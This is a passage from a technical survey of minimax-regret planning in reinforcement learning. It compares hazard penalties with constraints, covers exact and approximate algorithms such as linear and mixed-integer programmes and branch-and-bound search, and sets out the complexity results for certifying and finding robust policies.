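Nangue Tasse and colleagues appeal to the "reward hypothesis", the claim that maximising the expected sum of a single reward can express any goal. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, argues instead that problems are usually easier to specify with several objectives. Lindner and colleagues prove that even if two tasks share their transitions and limits, there may be no single penalty on states and actions that makes the best constrained policy for each task optimal in that task.

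We can test this with an agent that knows its task and chooses between three routes.

| Route | Chance of a hazard | Value in task 1 | Value in task 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.04 | 1 | 10 |
| Short | 0.1 | 2 | 20 |

With a limit of 0.05 and no randomisation, the middle route is best in both tasks. A penalty gives the same result only if $c$ is between 16.7 and 25 in task 1 and between 167 and 250 in task 2, so no single penalty works for both. At $c=20$ the agent takes the short route in task 2 and breaks the limit, and at $c=200$ it takes the long route in task 1 and gives up reward.

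Exclusion is different, because any penalty above 250 makes the long route best in both tasks. So the claim in *ROSARL* and the reply from Lindner and colleagues are compatible. One large penalty can enforce exclusion across labelled tasks with bounded rewards, but it can't reproduce a limit that allows some risk.

One fix is to scale the penalty separately for each task, as *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) does. If the rewards in task 2 are ten times larger only because they use different units, this is the common-scale problem again. If they really are worth ten times as much, the limit implies that the same hazard is much worse in task 2 than in task 1. With the same penalty of 100 in both tasks, the agent would take the long route in task 1 and the short route in task 2. Compared with the limit, this would raise its total value over the two tasks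 from 11 to 20 and its total hazard probability from 0.08 to 0.1.

This seems like a good trade if the same person faces both tasks. It is harder to defend if different people do, because those in task 2 would bear a 10% risk so that the total could be higher. A limit in every task gives each person the same protection.

Sometimes a penalty fails even in a single task. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that moves between a central state and two outer ones. It must spend at least a third of its time in each outer state and otherwise as much time as possible in the centre. Say the reward per step is 1 in the centre and $\lambda$ in each outer state. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the best policies spend half their time in the centre, which leaves too little for the outer states. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the agent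 stays in one outer state forever. If $\lambda=1$, every policy gets the same reward, so maximising reward does not favour the policies that meet the requirements.

They address this by continuing to adjust the weights while the agent runs and giving them to the policy as input. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) similarly shows that no fixed reward on states and actions can express a broad class of goals that includes constrained MDPs.

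*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* defends penalties by adding the accumulated cost to the state. Suitable penalties on this larger state can reproduce both absolute limits on the cost and limits on its tail. This helps when costs build up gradually, as with fuel, but not in the three-route example, because the agent chooses its route before it has incurred any cost.

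Constrained methods were safer in one set of experiments and less safe in another. In Lindner and colleagues' grids and driving simulation, methods that inferred a reward from demonstrations often learned unsafe policies, while inferred constraints stayed safe when the task changed. Their method allows only mixtures of the demonstrated policies, which are safe because the expected cost of a mixture is the average of its parts' costs. In the robot task from *ROSARL*, a learned penalty was safer than the constrained methods. The results probably differ because the *ROSARL* agent learns a new penalty from each task's values, so the penalty adjusts to that task's scale, whereas Lindner and colleagues test whether safety information carries over when the reward changes.

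## Exact computation in small finite environments

The worst-case regret of a given policy over a finite list of tasks is easy to compute exactly, with or without hazard penalties in the rewards. Finding the policy that minimizes it is harder, and how much harder depends mainly on whether the tasks have the same transitions.

### Evaluating one policy

We first solve each task $M_i$ for its best value $V^*(M_i)$, using a standard method such as value iteration. We then need the policy's own value in each task. Since the policy is fixed, its values satisfy one linear equation per state:

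$$V_i(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Bigl[R_i(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T_i(s'\mid s,a)\,V_i(s')\Bigr]$$

Solving these equations and averaging over the starting states gives $V(M_i,\pi)$. The largest gap $V^*(M_i)-V(M_i,\pi)$ is the worst-case regret.

Take the grid world with the "look" action and $\gamma=0.9$. A memoryless policy looks half the time at S, and otherwise goes left or right with equal probability and keeps to that side. If the hole is at L, it reaches the goal by the right-hand route a quarter of the time (for a return of 0.729), falls a quarter of the time, and is back at S two moves later the other half of the time. The value $v$ of S therefore satisfies

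$$v=\tfrac14(0.729)+\tfrac12(0.9^2)\,v\quad\Rightarrow\quad v\approx 0.306.$$

By symmetry, the value is the same with the hole at R, so the worst-case regret is $0.729-0.306=0.423$. The plain coin toss has a lower worst-case regret, 0.365, because a memoryless policy gains nothing from looking.

Solving the equations takes roughly $|S|^3$ operations per task. For 20 tasks with 500 states each, that is about 2.5 billion operations, or a few seconds on a laptop. The best values don't depend on the policy, so we compute them only once. For a policy with memory, we treat each pair of a state and a memory setting as one state. This method doesn't work if the possible transitions form a continuous range, because we can't go through them all.

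### Tasks that differ only in reward

Suppose the tasks have the same transitions, starting distribution and discount, and differ only in their reward functions $\mathbf r_1,\dots,\mathbf r_n$. A policy then has the same occupancy measure $\mathbf f$ in every task, and its value in task $i$ is $\mathbf r_i\cdot\mathbf f$. A list of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when, for every state $s'$,

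$$\sum_a f(s',a)=\mu(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}T(s'\mid s,a)\,f(s,a).$$

The left side counts the visits to $s'$, and the right side counts the ways of getting there. We can now write the whole problem as

$$\min_{\mathbf f,\,\delta}\;\delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad V^*(M_i)-\mathbf r_i\cdot\mathbf f\le\delta\;\;\text{for all }i,\quad \mathbf f\text{ valid}.$$

The best values are known constants, so the objective and constraints are linear in the unknowns. The problem is therefore a linear programme, which standard solvers handle in polynomial time. It has $|S||A|+1$ variables and, apart from the non-negativity conditions, $|S|+n$ constraints. The policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $f(s,a)/\sum_b f(s,b)$.

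Here is a case with a single decision, where the agent can head for either of two goals or choose a compromise.

| Action | Reward in task 1 | Reward in task 2 | Worst-case regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Goal 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Compromise | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

With one decision, the occupancy measure is just the three action probabilities $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, and the programme is to minimise $\delta$ subject to

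$$1-f_1-0.6f_3\le\delta,\qquad 1-f_2-0.7f_3\le\delta,\qquad f_1+f_2+f_3=1.$$

The compromise alone has a regret of 0.4 in task 1 and 0.3 in task 2, so shifting a little probability to goal 1 lowers the worst-case regret. The two regrets become equal at $f_1=1/11$ and $f_3=10/11$, where both are $4/11\approx 0.364$.

The solver also returns a weight for each task. These weights are the least favourable prior, which here puts 7/11 on task 1. Under that prior, goal 1 and the compromise both have an average regret of 4/11 and goal 2 has 7/11, so no policy can have a worst-case regret below 4/11. Anyone can check this bound by hand, without trusting the solver.

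By counting the constraints, we can show that there is always a solution that randomises in at most $n-1$ states. With two tasks, the agent therefore needs to randomise in at most one state. We can also limit the expected discounted number of hazard visits. This number is linear in $\mathbf f$, so the limit adds only one linear constraint.

### A continuous range of rewards

The linear programme needs one constraint per reward function, so it would need infinitely many if the rewards could take any value within certain bounds. The regret of a fixed policy is a convex function of the reward, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the allowed region, and the programme needs constraints only for the corners. But 50 unknown rewards, each with a lower and an upper bound, give $2^{50}$ corners, or about $10^{15}$.

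Regan and Boutilier therefore generate constraints only as needed. A master problem finds the best policy against a short list of reward functions, each paired with its best rival policy. A subproblem then finds the reward function and rival that give this policy the largest regret, and adds them to the list. The master problem gives a lower bound on the true minimax regret, because it leaves out some reward functions, and the subproblem gives an upper bound. The method stops when the two bounds are equal.

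In the example, suppose the true reward could be any blend of the two tasks. We start with an empty list of tasks and goal 1 as the policy. The subproblem returns task 2, where goal 1 has a regret of 1. The master problem then selects goal 2, and the subproblem returns task 1. With both tasks on the list, the master problem yields the mixture with a regret of 4/11. No blend gives this mixture a larger regret, so the method stops with two constraints that cover infinitely many rewards.

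The subproblem takes the most computation. It involves choosing a reward function and a rival policy together, and the rival's value is a product of the two. Regan and Boutilier turn it into a mixed-integer programme, which is a linear programme in which some variables must be whole numbers, with one yes-or-no variable for every state and action. They conclude that the exact method is feasible only for small MDPs, although the gap between the two answers shrinks quickly in the early rounds on random MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions.

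Allowing fractions in place of the yes-or-no variables makes the computation much faster, and the error in minimax regret was well under 10% on average. But the relaxed version gives only a lower bound, and a guarantee needs an upper bound, so a designer who uses it still needs to run the exact subproblem once on the final policy.

The main use of the calculation is to decide what to ask a user about their preferences. The best questions are about rewards that are still uncertain and that the current policy or its strongest alternative often collects. With 50 unknown rewards, fewer than 100 yes-or-no questions on average brought the minimax regret to zero, while about two-thirds of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained. So the agent can find the best policy without learning the user's preferences in detail.

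Another way to speed up the subproblem is to list in advance every "nondominated" policy, meaning every policy that is best for some possible reward function. The strongest rival is always on this list, so the subproblem becomes one ordinary linear programme per listed policy. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2011) builds the list by moving through the space of rewards. Each nondominated policy is optimal in one convex region of this space, and the algorithm crosses each boundary to find the neighbouring policy.

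In the example, let $\theta$ be the weight on task 1 in the blend. Goal 2 is best for $\theta$ up to 1/3, the compromise from there to 7/11, and goal 1 above that. The algorithm would start in one of these intervals and find the others by crossing 1/3 and 7/11. Its running time grows linearly with the number of nondominated policies, more slowly than that of an earlier method by Regan and Boutilier. The number of nondominated policies can be very large, so large problems can still be hard.

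### Why different transitions break the linear programme

If the transitions differ, the same policy visits states at different rates in different tasks. Each task then needs its own occupancy measure $\mathbf f_i$, and we have to require that they all come from one policy:

$$f_i(s,a)\sum_b f_j(s,b)=f_j(s,a)\sum_b f_i(s,b)\quad\text{for all }i,j,s,a.$$

These constraints multiply unknowns together, so the programme is no longer linear.

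A small example shows that this obstacle is inherent to the problem, not just a result of how it is written. The agent starts at X, may pass through Y, and gets an undiscounted reward of 1 for reaching the goal. A memoryless policy takes action a with probability $p$ at X and $q$ at Y, and otherwise takes action b.

| Task | At X | At Y | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | a leads to Y, b fails | a reaches the goal, b fails | $pq$ |
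| 2 | b reaches the goal, a fails | never reached | $1-p$ |
| 3 | both lead to Y | b reaches the goal, a fails | $1-q$ |

The best value is 1 in every task, so the regrets are $1-pq$, $p$ and $q$. The largest regret is lowest when all three are equal, which requires $1-p^2=p$, so $p=q=(\sqrt5-1)/2\approx 0.618$. A linear programme with rational data has a rational optimal value, so no linear programme built from these tasks can give this answer.

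The agent can do better by tossing a coin before it starts and then taking either action a everywhere or action b everywhere. It succeeds half the time in each task, for a worst-case regret of 1/2. Choosing such a lottery is again a linear problem, because a lottery's value is the average of its policies' values, weighted by their probabilities. But there is one probability for every deterministic policy, and a 4×4 grid with four moves has $4^{16}$ policies, about 4.3 billion.

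### The mixed-integer programme

One way to avoid the products is to allow only deterministic memoryless policies. *Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Ahmed et al., 2013) does this with a mixed-integer programme that finds the best such policy exactly.

We can write a programme of this kind as follows. For each state and action there is a variable $x(s,a)$, which is 1 if the policy takes that action and 0 otherwise, and exactly one action per state gets a 1. Each task $i$ also has a variable $V_i(s)$ for the policy's value from each state. The programme minimises $\delta$ subject to

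$$V_i(s)\le R_i(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T_i(s'\mid s,a)V_i(s')+B\,(1-x(s,a))$$

$$V^*(M_i)-\sum_s\mu_i(s)V_i(s)\le\delta$$

for every task, state and action, where $B$ is a large number. If the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, the last term of the first constraint vanishes and $V_i(s)$ can't exceed what the action really delivers. For every other action, $B$ makes the constraint too loose to matter. Minimising $\delta$ pushes the values up to these limits, so in the tasks that determine the worst case they equal the policy's true values. All tasks share the variables $x(s,a)$, so they all use the same policy.

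Solvers for such programmes first allow fractional values of $x$, which gives a lower bound on $\delta$, and then fix the variables one at a time. The bound is poor if $B$ is large. Setting $x$ to 1/4 for each of four actions loosens every constraint by $\tfrac34B$, and the programme can then use values that no policy achieves. In general $B$ may have to be as large as the range of rewards divided by $1-\gamma$, which is 1,000 times that range at $\gamma=0.999$. If every value is the probability of reaching a goal, $B=1$ is enough.

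### Myopic regret

According to Rigter and colleagues, Ahmed and colleagues also proposed a substitute for regret that takes less computation, called cumulative expected myopic regret. It compares each action's immediate reward only with the best immediate reward available in the same state and adds up the differences over time, so it doesn't require the best values $V^*$.

Myopic regret ignores the later consequences of actions. In the grid world, an agent that stays at S forever never passes up an immediate reward, because no cell next to S gives one. Its myopic regret is therefore 0, although its true regret is 1. Stepping into the hole also adds no myopic regret.

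The substitute also did badly in experiments. In Lutz and colleagues' tests, a version that looked three steps ahead produced a policy with a worst-case regret of 31.5 on a power-management problem, where the lowest possible was 5.92. In that problem, sleeping always has the smallest immediate penalty, but requests pile up and the device eventually loses some, which carries a much larger penalty. Looking three steps ahead may not be enough to account for those losses. Rigter and colleagues found that the one-step version performed poorly in all three of their test domains.

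### The regret Bellman equation

Rigter and colleagues' own method charges each action for the long-term value it gives up. In terms of rewards and with a discount, their equation for a policy in a single known task is

$$\mathrm{reg}(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Bigl[\underbrace{V^*(s)-R(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)V^*(s')}_{\text{value lost by this action}}+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\mathrm{reg}(s')\Bigr].$$

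If we follow the equation from step to step, each $V^*(s')$ appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so the two cancel. This leaves the best value at the start minus the policy's value, which is the regret.

In the grid world with $\gamma=0.9$ and a hole at L, the agent that goes left loses 0.139 on its first move, because it would now have to turn back. It loses the remaining 0.590 by stepping into the hole, for a total of 0.729. The agent that stays at S loses 0.073 on every move, which also adds up to 0.729 after discounting. The equation therefore gives the correct regret for both policies and shows how much each move contributes.

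Rigter and colleagues turn the equation into a game to find a policy for many tasks. In each state, the agent picks the action with the smallest regret, assuming that an adversary responds with the worst task for that step. If the tasks are whole MDPs, this overestimates the regret, because the adversary can switch tasks between steps. They acknowledge this but claim that the method is exact when the uncertainty is independent across states and actions, as it is for worst-case value.

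The following example disproves the claim. The numbers are costs, so regret is the cost incurred minus the lowest attainable cost. The two uncertain costs are independent.

| State | Action | Leads to | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | Direct | goal | 0.65 |
| Start | Gamble | goal | 0.2 or 2 |
| Start | Onward | middle | 0 |
| Middle | Steady | goal | 0.5 |
| Middle | Risky | goal | 0 or 1 |

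Going onward and then taking the steady action always costs 0.5. This policy's largest regret is 0.5, when the risky action costs 0, and every other deterministic policy has a larger one. But the method adds two regrets that can't occur in the same task. It counts 0.5 for the steady action, assuming the risky action costs 0, and 0.3 for going onward, assuming the risky action costs 1 and the gamble costs 0.2. The total is 0.8, so the method rates the direct route as better and picks it, even though that route's largest regret is 0.65.

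The argument fails because the best attainable value, $V^*$, depends on the whole task. The adversary can choose each cost independently, but it must choose a single cost for the risky action, and that cost affects $V^*$ in both states.

The equation is therefore exact for one policy in one task, and otherwise the method gives an upper bound on worst-case regret. Rigter and colleagues can tighten the bound by making the adversary keep the same task for $n$ steps at a time. In the example, $n=2$ is enough to give the exact answer. Multiplying $n$ by a whole number never makes the optimised bound worse. However, each update then requires a mixed-integer programme whose size grows exponentially with $n$. They also prove a limit on the error for $n=1$, but part of that limit grows with the square of the episode length, so the limit is useful mainly when the tasks are very similar.

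With larger $n$, their policies had lower worst-case regret than those from the mixed-integer programme, both on simulated disaster-rescue grids and on routes for an underwater glider in the Norwegian Sea. This is possible even though the programme is exact, because their policies may also depend on the number of steps since the last update, and this limited memory can reduce regret.

### Branch and bound

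Lutz and colleagues search directly through the deterministic memoryless policies. Their algorithm, KAPS, keeps a collection of policy sets. It describes each set by rules that force or forbid certain actions in certain states, and it begins with one set that contains every policy. It then repeats the following steps:

1. It picks a set, half the time the one with the lowest lower bound on regret, and half the time the one whose best known policy looks most promising.
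2. It computes a lower bound for the set by solving each task separately under the set's rules. The largest loss compared with the unrestricted best value is the bound. This is optimistic, since each task may use a different policy from the set. If the bound is no better than the lowest regret found so far, the algorithm discards the whole set.
3. It guesses a good policy by averaging the tasks into one MDP and solving that under the same rules. It then evaluates the guess exactly on every task.
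4. It splits the set in two. Among the states still open, it takes the one that the guessed policy visits most. One half of the split forces the guessed action there and the other half forbids it.

The search ends when no remaining set could contain a better policy. Each split covers all the policies in the original set and the bounds are valid, so the result is optimal.

In the example with X and Y, the bounds let the algorithm finish without considering Y. Forcing action a at X makes task 2 impossible, so every policy that takes a at X has a worst-case regret of 1. Forbidding a at X makes task 1 impossible, so all the other policies also have a worst-case regret of 1. This proves that 1 is the smallest worst-case regret of any deterministic memoryless policy.

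Lutz and colleagues compared KAPS with the mixed-integer programme on 13 instances, allowing five minutes for each on a laptop. KAPS proved its policy optimal on nine instances, six of them within a second, and the programme did so on three. KAPS found the lowest regret of any method on 11 instances, and its regret was 0.01 above the lowest on the other two.

The gap between the two methods was largest outside Frozen Lake. On a machine-maintenance problem with 501 states and 18 tasks, both found a policy with a regret of 59.9. KAPS proved it optimal in 9 seconds, while the programme's lower bound was about 2% of that figure after five minutes. A bound this weak would be expected if the programme uses a large constant like $B$. The maintenance tasks differ only in costs, so the occupancy-measure programme would find the best randomised policy for them without any search.

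The Frozen Lake instances were harder. The tasks differ in where the holes are. The ice is slippery, so the agent moves in the chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slides to either side. The table gives each method's regret, followed by the time it took to prove the result or the remaining gap as a share of that regret. The last column combines the two methods' bounds.

| Grid | Hole layouts | KAPS | Mixed-integer programme | Smallest worst-case regret |
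| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4×4 | 7 | 1.00, under 1 s | 1.00, under 1 s | 1.00 |
| 5×5 | 5 | 0.83, 91 s | 0.83, 202 s | 0.83 |
| 6×6 | 5 | 0.70, gap 5.7% | 0.69, gap 4.3% | 0.66 to 0.69 |
| 7×7 | 5 | 0.88, gap 15.9% | 0.87, gap 14.9% | 0.74 to 0.87 |
| 8×8 | 5 | 0.84, gap 20.2% | 0.84, gap 22.6% | 0.67 to 0.84 |

Neither method finished a proof on grids of 6×6 or larger, and KAPS has no clear advantage there. The number of states is a poor guide to difficulty, since 36 were too many here but 501 were not too many in the maintenance problem. The grids are probably hard partly because a slipping agent can end up almost anywhere, so the action in nearly every cell matters. The holes also conflict only through the combined effect of many cells, so a bound that solves each layout separately rises slowly. An unfinished search is still useful because it gives a range for the answer.

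A proof of optimality is more useful for confirming that a policy is good than for finding one. A simple heuristic takes the best policy for each task, evaluates it on all the others and keeps the one with the lowest worst-case regret. On five of the nine instances that KAPS solved, this heuristic matched the optimum in about a second or less. On a taxi problem, its policy had a worst-case regret of 21.3, compared with an optimum of 12.5, and its output would not have shown that a better policy existed.

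### Preparing more than one policy

If the agent learns the task before it has to act, it can choose from several prepared policies. In the earlier table of three policies, R is the best single policy, with a worst-case regret of 3. If we can prepare two, we do best with A and M, even though that leaves out R. A is optimal in T1 and T2, and M is optimal in T3, so the worst-case regret falls to zero.

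Choosing $k$ policies is the same as dividing the tasks into $k$ groups and finding the best policy for each group. KAPS therefore adds an outer search, which assigns tasks to groups one at a time, starting with those that conflict most with another task. Adding a task to a group can never lower the group's minimax regret, so a lower bound for any two tasks in a group is also a lower bound for the whole group. In the table, each of the three policies has a worst-case regret of at least 3 on T1 and T3. Once the algorithm has found a division with zero regret, it can discard every division that puts those two tasks together. This matters because there are 131,071 ways to divide 18 tasks into two groups.

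On every benchmark, adding a second policy reduced regret more than adding any later one. It eliminated regret on the power-management problem and the smallest Frozen Lake, and reduced it substantially on the others. On maintenance problems with up to 501 states or up to 100 tasks, KAPS found provably optimal pairs of policies within about 100 seconds.

Engelen and colleagues study the same idea for continuous uncertainty, using an actuator whose slip level $p$ is an unknown number between 0 and 1. The designer can set the calibration $c$ to any multiple of 1/8, and the actuator succeeds with probability $1-(p-c)^2$. The regret of a calibration is its squared distance from $p$ minus the squared distance of the closest available calibration from $p$.

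| Prepared calibrations | Worst-case regret |
| --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1/2, 1 | 1/16 |
| 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 1 | 1/64 |

Smaller sets can achieve such results. The worst-case regret is 1/16 for the pair 1/4 and 3/4, and 1/64 for the four odd multiples of 1/8. Each doubling of the number of well-placed policies, from one to two and from two to four, therefore divides the regret by four.

They also tested larger problems, but only estimated the regret, using 1,000 random environments. In a model of data-centre cooling, the estimated regret fell from 14.28 with one policy to 3.86 with two and 0.80 with ten. The drop from one policy to two may be exaggerated in some problems, because the method picks the single policy by clustering, not by minimising its regret. On the smallest drone problem, the single policy had an estimated regret of 0.053, but another candidate scored about 0.039 on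 a rougher measure, and two policies reached 0.032.

The larger difference from KAPS is that the task stays hidden in their setting. The agent has to find out which prepared policy works best by trying them over many runs, but the regret figures assume it already knows. In the cooling model with ten policies, the agent had identified the best one in only about half the trials after 10,000 runs, although by then the policy it recommended was almost as good.

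## Why exact computation becomes intractable

Neither KAPS nor the mixed-integer programme could prove its policy optimal on the 6×6 Frozen Lake within five minutes. A better algorithm might solve that grid in time, but there are strong reasons to think that no algorithm is fast on every family of tasks.

The reasons come from complexity theory, which studies how quickly the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the size of its input. An algorithm is fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, which most researchers think is impossible. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory,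 however long it takes, and its hardest problems are at least as hard as any in NP. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. The theory of the reals concerns statements about polynomial equations and inequalities whose unknowns are real numbers, and deciding whether such statements are true is also at least as hard as any problem in NP.

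### A logic puzzle as a family of tasks

Lutz and colleagues prove that minimising worst-case regret is NP-hard by turning a well-known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a family of tasks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each containing three literals (a literal is a variable or its negation). The problem is to decide whether some choice of truth values makes at least one literal true in every clause. Their example has two clauses:

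$$(a\lor b\lor c)\;\land\;(\lnot a\lor\lnot b\lor d)$$

The family has one task per clause. All tasks share the same states, one for each variable and two final states, "satisfied" and "unsatisfied". The agent starts at $a$ and chooses "true" or "false" in each variable's state. If its choice makes the task's clause true, it moves to "satisfied" and gets a reward of 1. Otherwise it moves to the next variable, or to "unsatisfied" if no variables are left.

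| State | Task 1: $a\lor b\lor c$ | Task 2: $\lnot a\lor\lnot b\lor d$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $a$ | true: satisfied; false: go to $b$ | false: satisfied; true: go to $b$ |
| $b$ | true: satisfied; false: go to $c$ | false: satisfied; true: go to $c$ |
| $c$ | true: satisfied; false: go to $d$ | go to $d$ either way |
| $d$ | unsatisfied either way | true: satisfied; false: unsatisfied |

A deterministic memoryless policy picks one action per state, which amounts to choosing truth values. Suppose the policy makes $a$ and $b$ true and $d$ false. It succeeds immediately in task 1, but in task 2 it passes through all four states and fails, so its worst-case regret is 1. If it makes $a$ true and $b$ false, it succeeds at $a$ in task 1 and at $b$ in task 2, so its regret is zero in both.

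The best attainable value is 1 in every task, because any single clause can be satisfied on its own. A policy therefore has zero worst-case regret exactly when the truth values it assigns satisfy the whole formula. A formula with $m$ clauses and $n$ variables gives $m$ tasks with $n+2$ states each, so a fast algorithm for minimax regret would also be a fast algorithm for 3-SAT.

The argument works only if every success is worth the same, which is true without discounting. With discounting, the reward for succeeding at the $i$-th variable should be $\gamma^{-(i-1)}$ to cancel the discount. The published proof leaves out this correction, but the omission doesn't fundamentally affect the theorem.

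Approximating the minimum doesn't help here. Every deterministic policy in such a family has a worst-case regret of 0 or 1, so an algorithm that always came within, say, 0.9 of the minimum would have to find a satisfying choice whenever one exists.

Lutz and colleagues state the theorem for deterministic memoryless policies, but the same construction also covers policies that use memory or randomise. Until the agent succeeds, it sees the same states in the same order in every task, so it can't use memory to work out which task it is in. A policy that randomises has zero regret only if every set of truth values it might pick satisfies the formula. Deciding whether zero regret is possible is therefore NP-hard for all these classes of policy. Randomisation does make a decent approximation easy. If each clause contains three different variables, an agent that tosses a fair coin in every state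 fails only when all three relevant tosses go wrong, so its regret is 1/8 in every task, whatever the formula.

### Checking one policy against a continuous range

With a finite list of tasks, checking a given policy is easy, even though finding the best one is hard. Checking is no longer easy when the transition probabilities can lie anywhere in a continuous range.

Engelen and colleagues give a small example with a discount of 1/2. The agent's first action leads to a goal worth 2 with probability $1-x$ and to a cell $c$ with probability $x$, where $x$ could be anything from 0 to 1. At $c$, one policy returns to the start and tries again. The other gives up and gets nothing. Their values are

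$$V_{\text{retry}}=\tfrac12\Bigl(x\cdot\tfrac12V_{\text{retry}}+(1-x)\cdot2\Bigr)=\frac{1-x}{1-x/4},\qquad V_{\text{quit}}=1-x,$$

and the gap between them is

$$V_{\text{retry}}-V_{\text{quit}}=\frac{x(1-x)}{4-x}.$$

Trying again is never worse than giving up, so if these are the only options, the gap is the regret of giving up. It is zero at $x=0$, where the agent never lands in $c$, and at $x=1$, where trying again never works. In between it is positive, and setting its derivative to zero gives $x^2-8x+4=0$. The gap is therefore largest at $x=4-2\sqrt3\approx0.536$, where it equals $7-4\sqrt3\approx0.072$, about 13% of the attainable value at that $x$. Checking only the two endpoints would wrongly suggest that giving up has no regret.

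The peak lies inside the interval because the agent can return to the same uncertain transition. Engelen and colleagues prove that the largest gap occurs at some combination of extremes if the uncertainty is rectangular and neither policy can return to an uncertain transition that both of them use. Roughly, if a policy meets a transition at most once, its value changes linearly with that transition's probability. But 30 uncertain transitions with two extremes each still give about a billion combinations to check.

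Loops can also introduce sums of square roots. Engelen and colleagues combine many loops like the one above to build problems in which the largest gap includes such a sum. Comparing the gap with a threshold then means deciding whether a sum of square roots is above or below a given whole number. Sums of square roots can be extremely close to each other. For example, $\sqrt{10}+\sqrt{11}$ and $\sqrt5+\sqrt{18}$ are both 6.479 to three decimal places, though they differ in the fourth. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method that always settles such comparisons.

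### Letting nature choose the truth values

Checking is hard even without loops. To show this, Engelen and colleagues use a 3-SAT formula again, but now nature rather than the policy picks the truth values. Leaving out some bookkeeping, each occurrence of a variable has its own uncertain transition, which sets the truth value of that occurrence. Because the uncertainty is rectangular, nature can give a variable inconsistent values, making it true in one clause and false in another.

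The construction uses two policies that pass through the same uncertain transitions:

- The clause policy goes through the whole formula and gets a reward of 1 if every clause has a true literal.
- The consistency policy picks a variable at random and gets a reward of −1 if all copies of that variable agree.

The gap between their values is therefore the fraction of variables whose copies agree, plus 1 if every clause holds. In the two-clause formula, nature can make $a$ true and $b$ false everywhere, for a gap of 2. If it instead makes $a$ true in the first clause and false in the second, both clauses still hold, but the copies of one of the four variables disagree, so the gap is only 1.75. If a formula with $n$ variables has no solution, nature has to leave a clause false or give different values to the copies of at least one variable, so the gap is at most $2-1/n$.

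Confirming that the gap stays below 2 is therefore as hard as proving that a formula has no solution. This makes the problem coNP-hard, where coNP is the counterpart of NP in which "no" answers, rather than "yes" answers, are easy to check.

Regret compares a policy with the best policy for the true transitions rather than with a fixed alternative, so the argument needs one more step. Engelen and colleagues add bonus actions that copy the clause policy's moves but give so much extra reward that taking them is always optimal. The consistency policy never takes them, so its regret is the original gap between the two policies plus a known constant. Checking the regret of a given policy is therefore also coNP-hard.

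Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) had already claimed a closely related result in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*. They look for the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over a baseline policy already in use. They state that even finding the transitions under which a given policy compares worst with the baseline is NP-hard. According to Engelen and colleagues, the original proof works only under a restriction on the policies. The construction with the clause and consistency policies removes that restriction and so gives a complete proof of the claim.

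### When one unknown affects several transitions

Dropping rectangularity makes checking harder still, because one unknown number can then govern several transitions. Suppose a policy can take a branch worth nothing or a gamble, and the policy we want to check takes the branch worth nothing. The gamble tosses a coin. On heads, the agent has to survive one uncertain step and then gets 2. On tails, it has to survive two uncertain steps and then gets −2. If every step has the same unknown survival probability $p$, the gamble is worth

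$$\tfrac12\cdot2p-\tfrac12\cdot2p^2=p-p^2$$

without discounting. The policy's worst-case regret is the largest value of this polynomial, which is 1/4 at $p=1/2$.

We can build any polynomial this way, using a chain of uncertain steps for each term. The policy then has zero regret exactly when the polynomial is never positive for variables from 0 to 1. So a general method for checking whether regret is zero could also decide whether any given polynomial is never positive on that range. This problem is complete for ∀ℝ, the class of problems that can be expressed as deciding whether inequalities hold for all real values of their variables.

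If we treated the three steps in the gamble as independent, the calculation would be trivial, because in the worst case the agent would survive the step after heads and fail the one after tails. But the answer would be 1 instead of 1/4. As with the second hole in the grid world, we would be solving a different problem by treating connected unknowns as separate.

### Certification and synthesis

Engelen and colleagues distinguish certification from synthesis. Certification means checking that a given policy or set of policies has worst-case regret below some threshold, and synthesis means finding one that does. They consider memoryless policies, which may randomise, and transition probabilities that satisfy given linear constraints.

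| Problem | General uncertainty | Rectangular uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certify one policy | ∀ℝ-complete | coNP-hard, and at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number |
| Certify a set of policies | ∀ℝ-complete | ∀ℝ-complete |
| Find one policy | at least ∀ℝ-hard, at most ∃∀ℝ | NP-hard, coNP-hard, and at least as hard as comparing two sums of square roots |
| Find up to $k$ policies | ∃∀ℝ-complete | hard even for $k=1$, exact class unknown |

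The symbols ∃ ("there is") and ∀ ("for all") follow the definition of minimax regret. Certifying a policy means showing that the gap is below the threshold for all possible transitions and all rivals, which is a "for all" statement about real numbers. Finding a policy means showing that there is a table of action probabilities for which this holds. ∃∀ℝ is the class of such "there is … such that for all …" statements. All the problems in the table lie within PSPACE, so an algorithm can solve them with polynomial memory, though perhaps not in a reasonable time.

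Rectangular uncertainty makes maximin value tractable, but the table shows that it helps little with regret. Maximising regret means making the policy do badly and the rival do well, but both may use the same transition.

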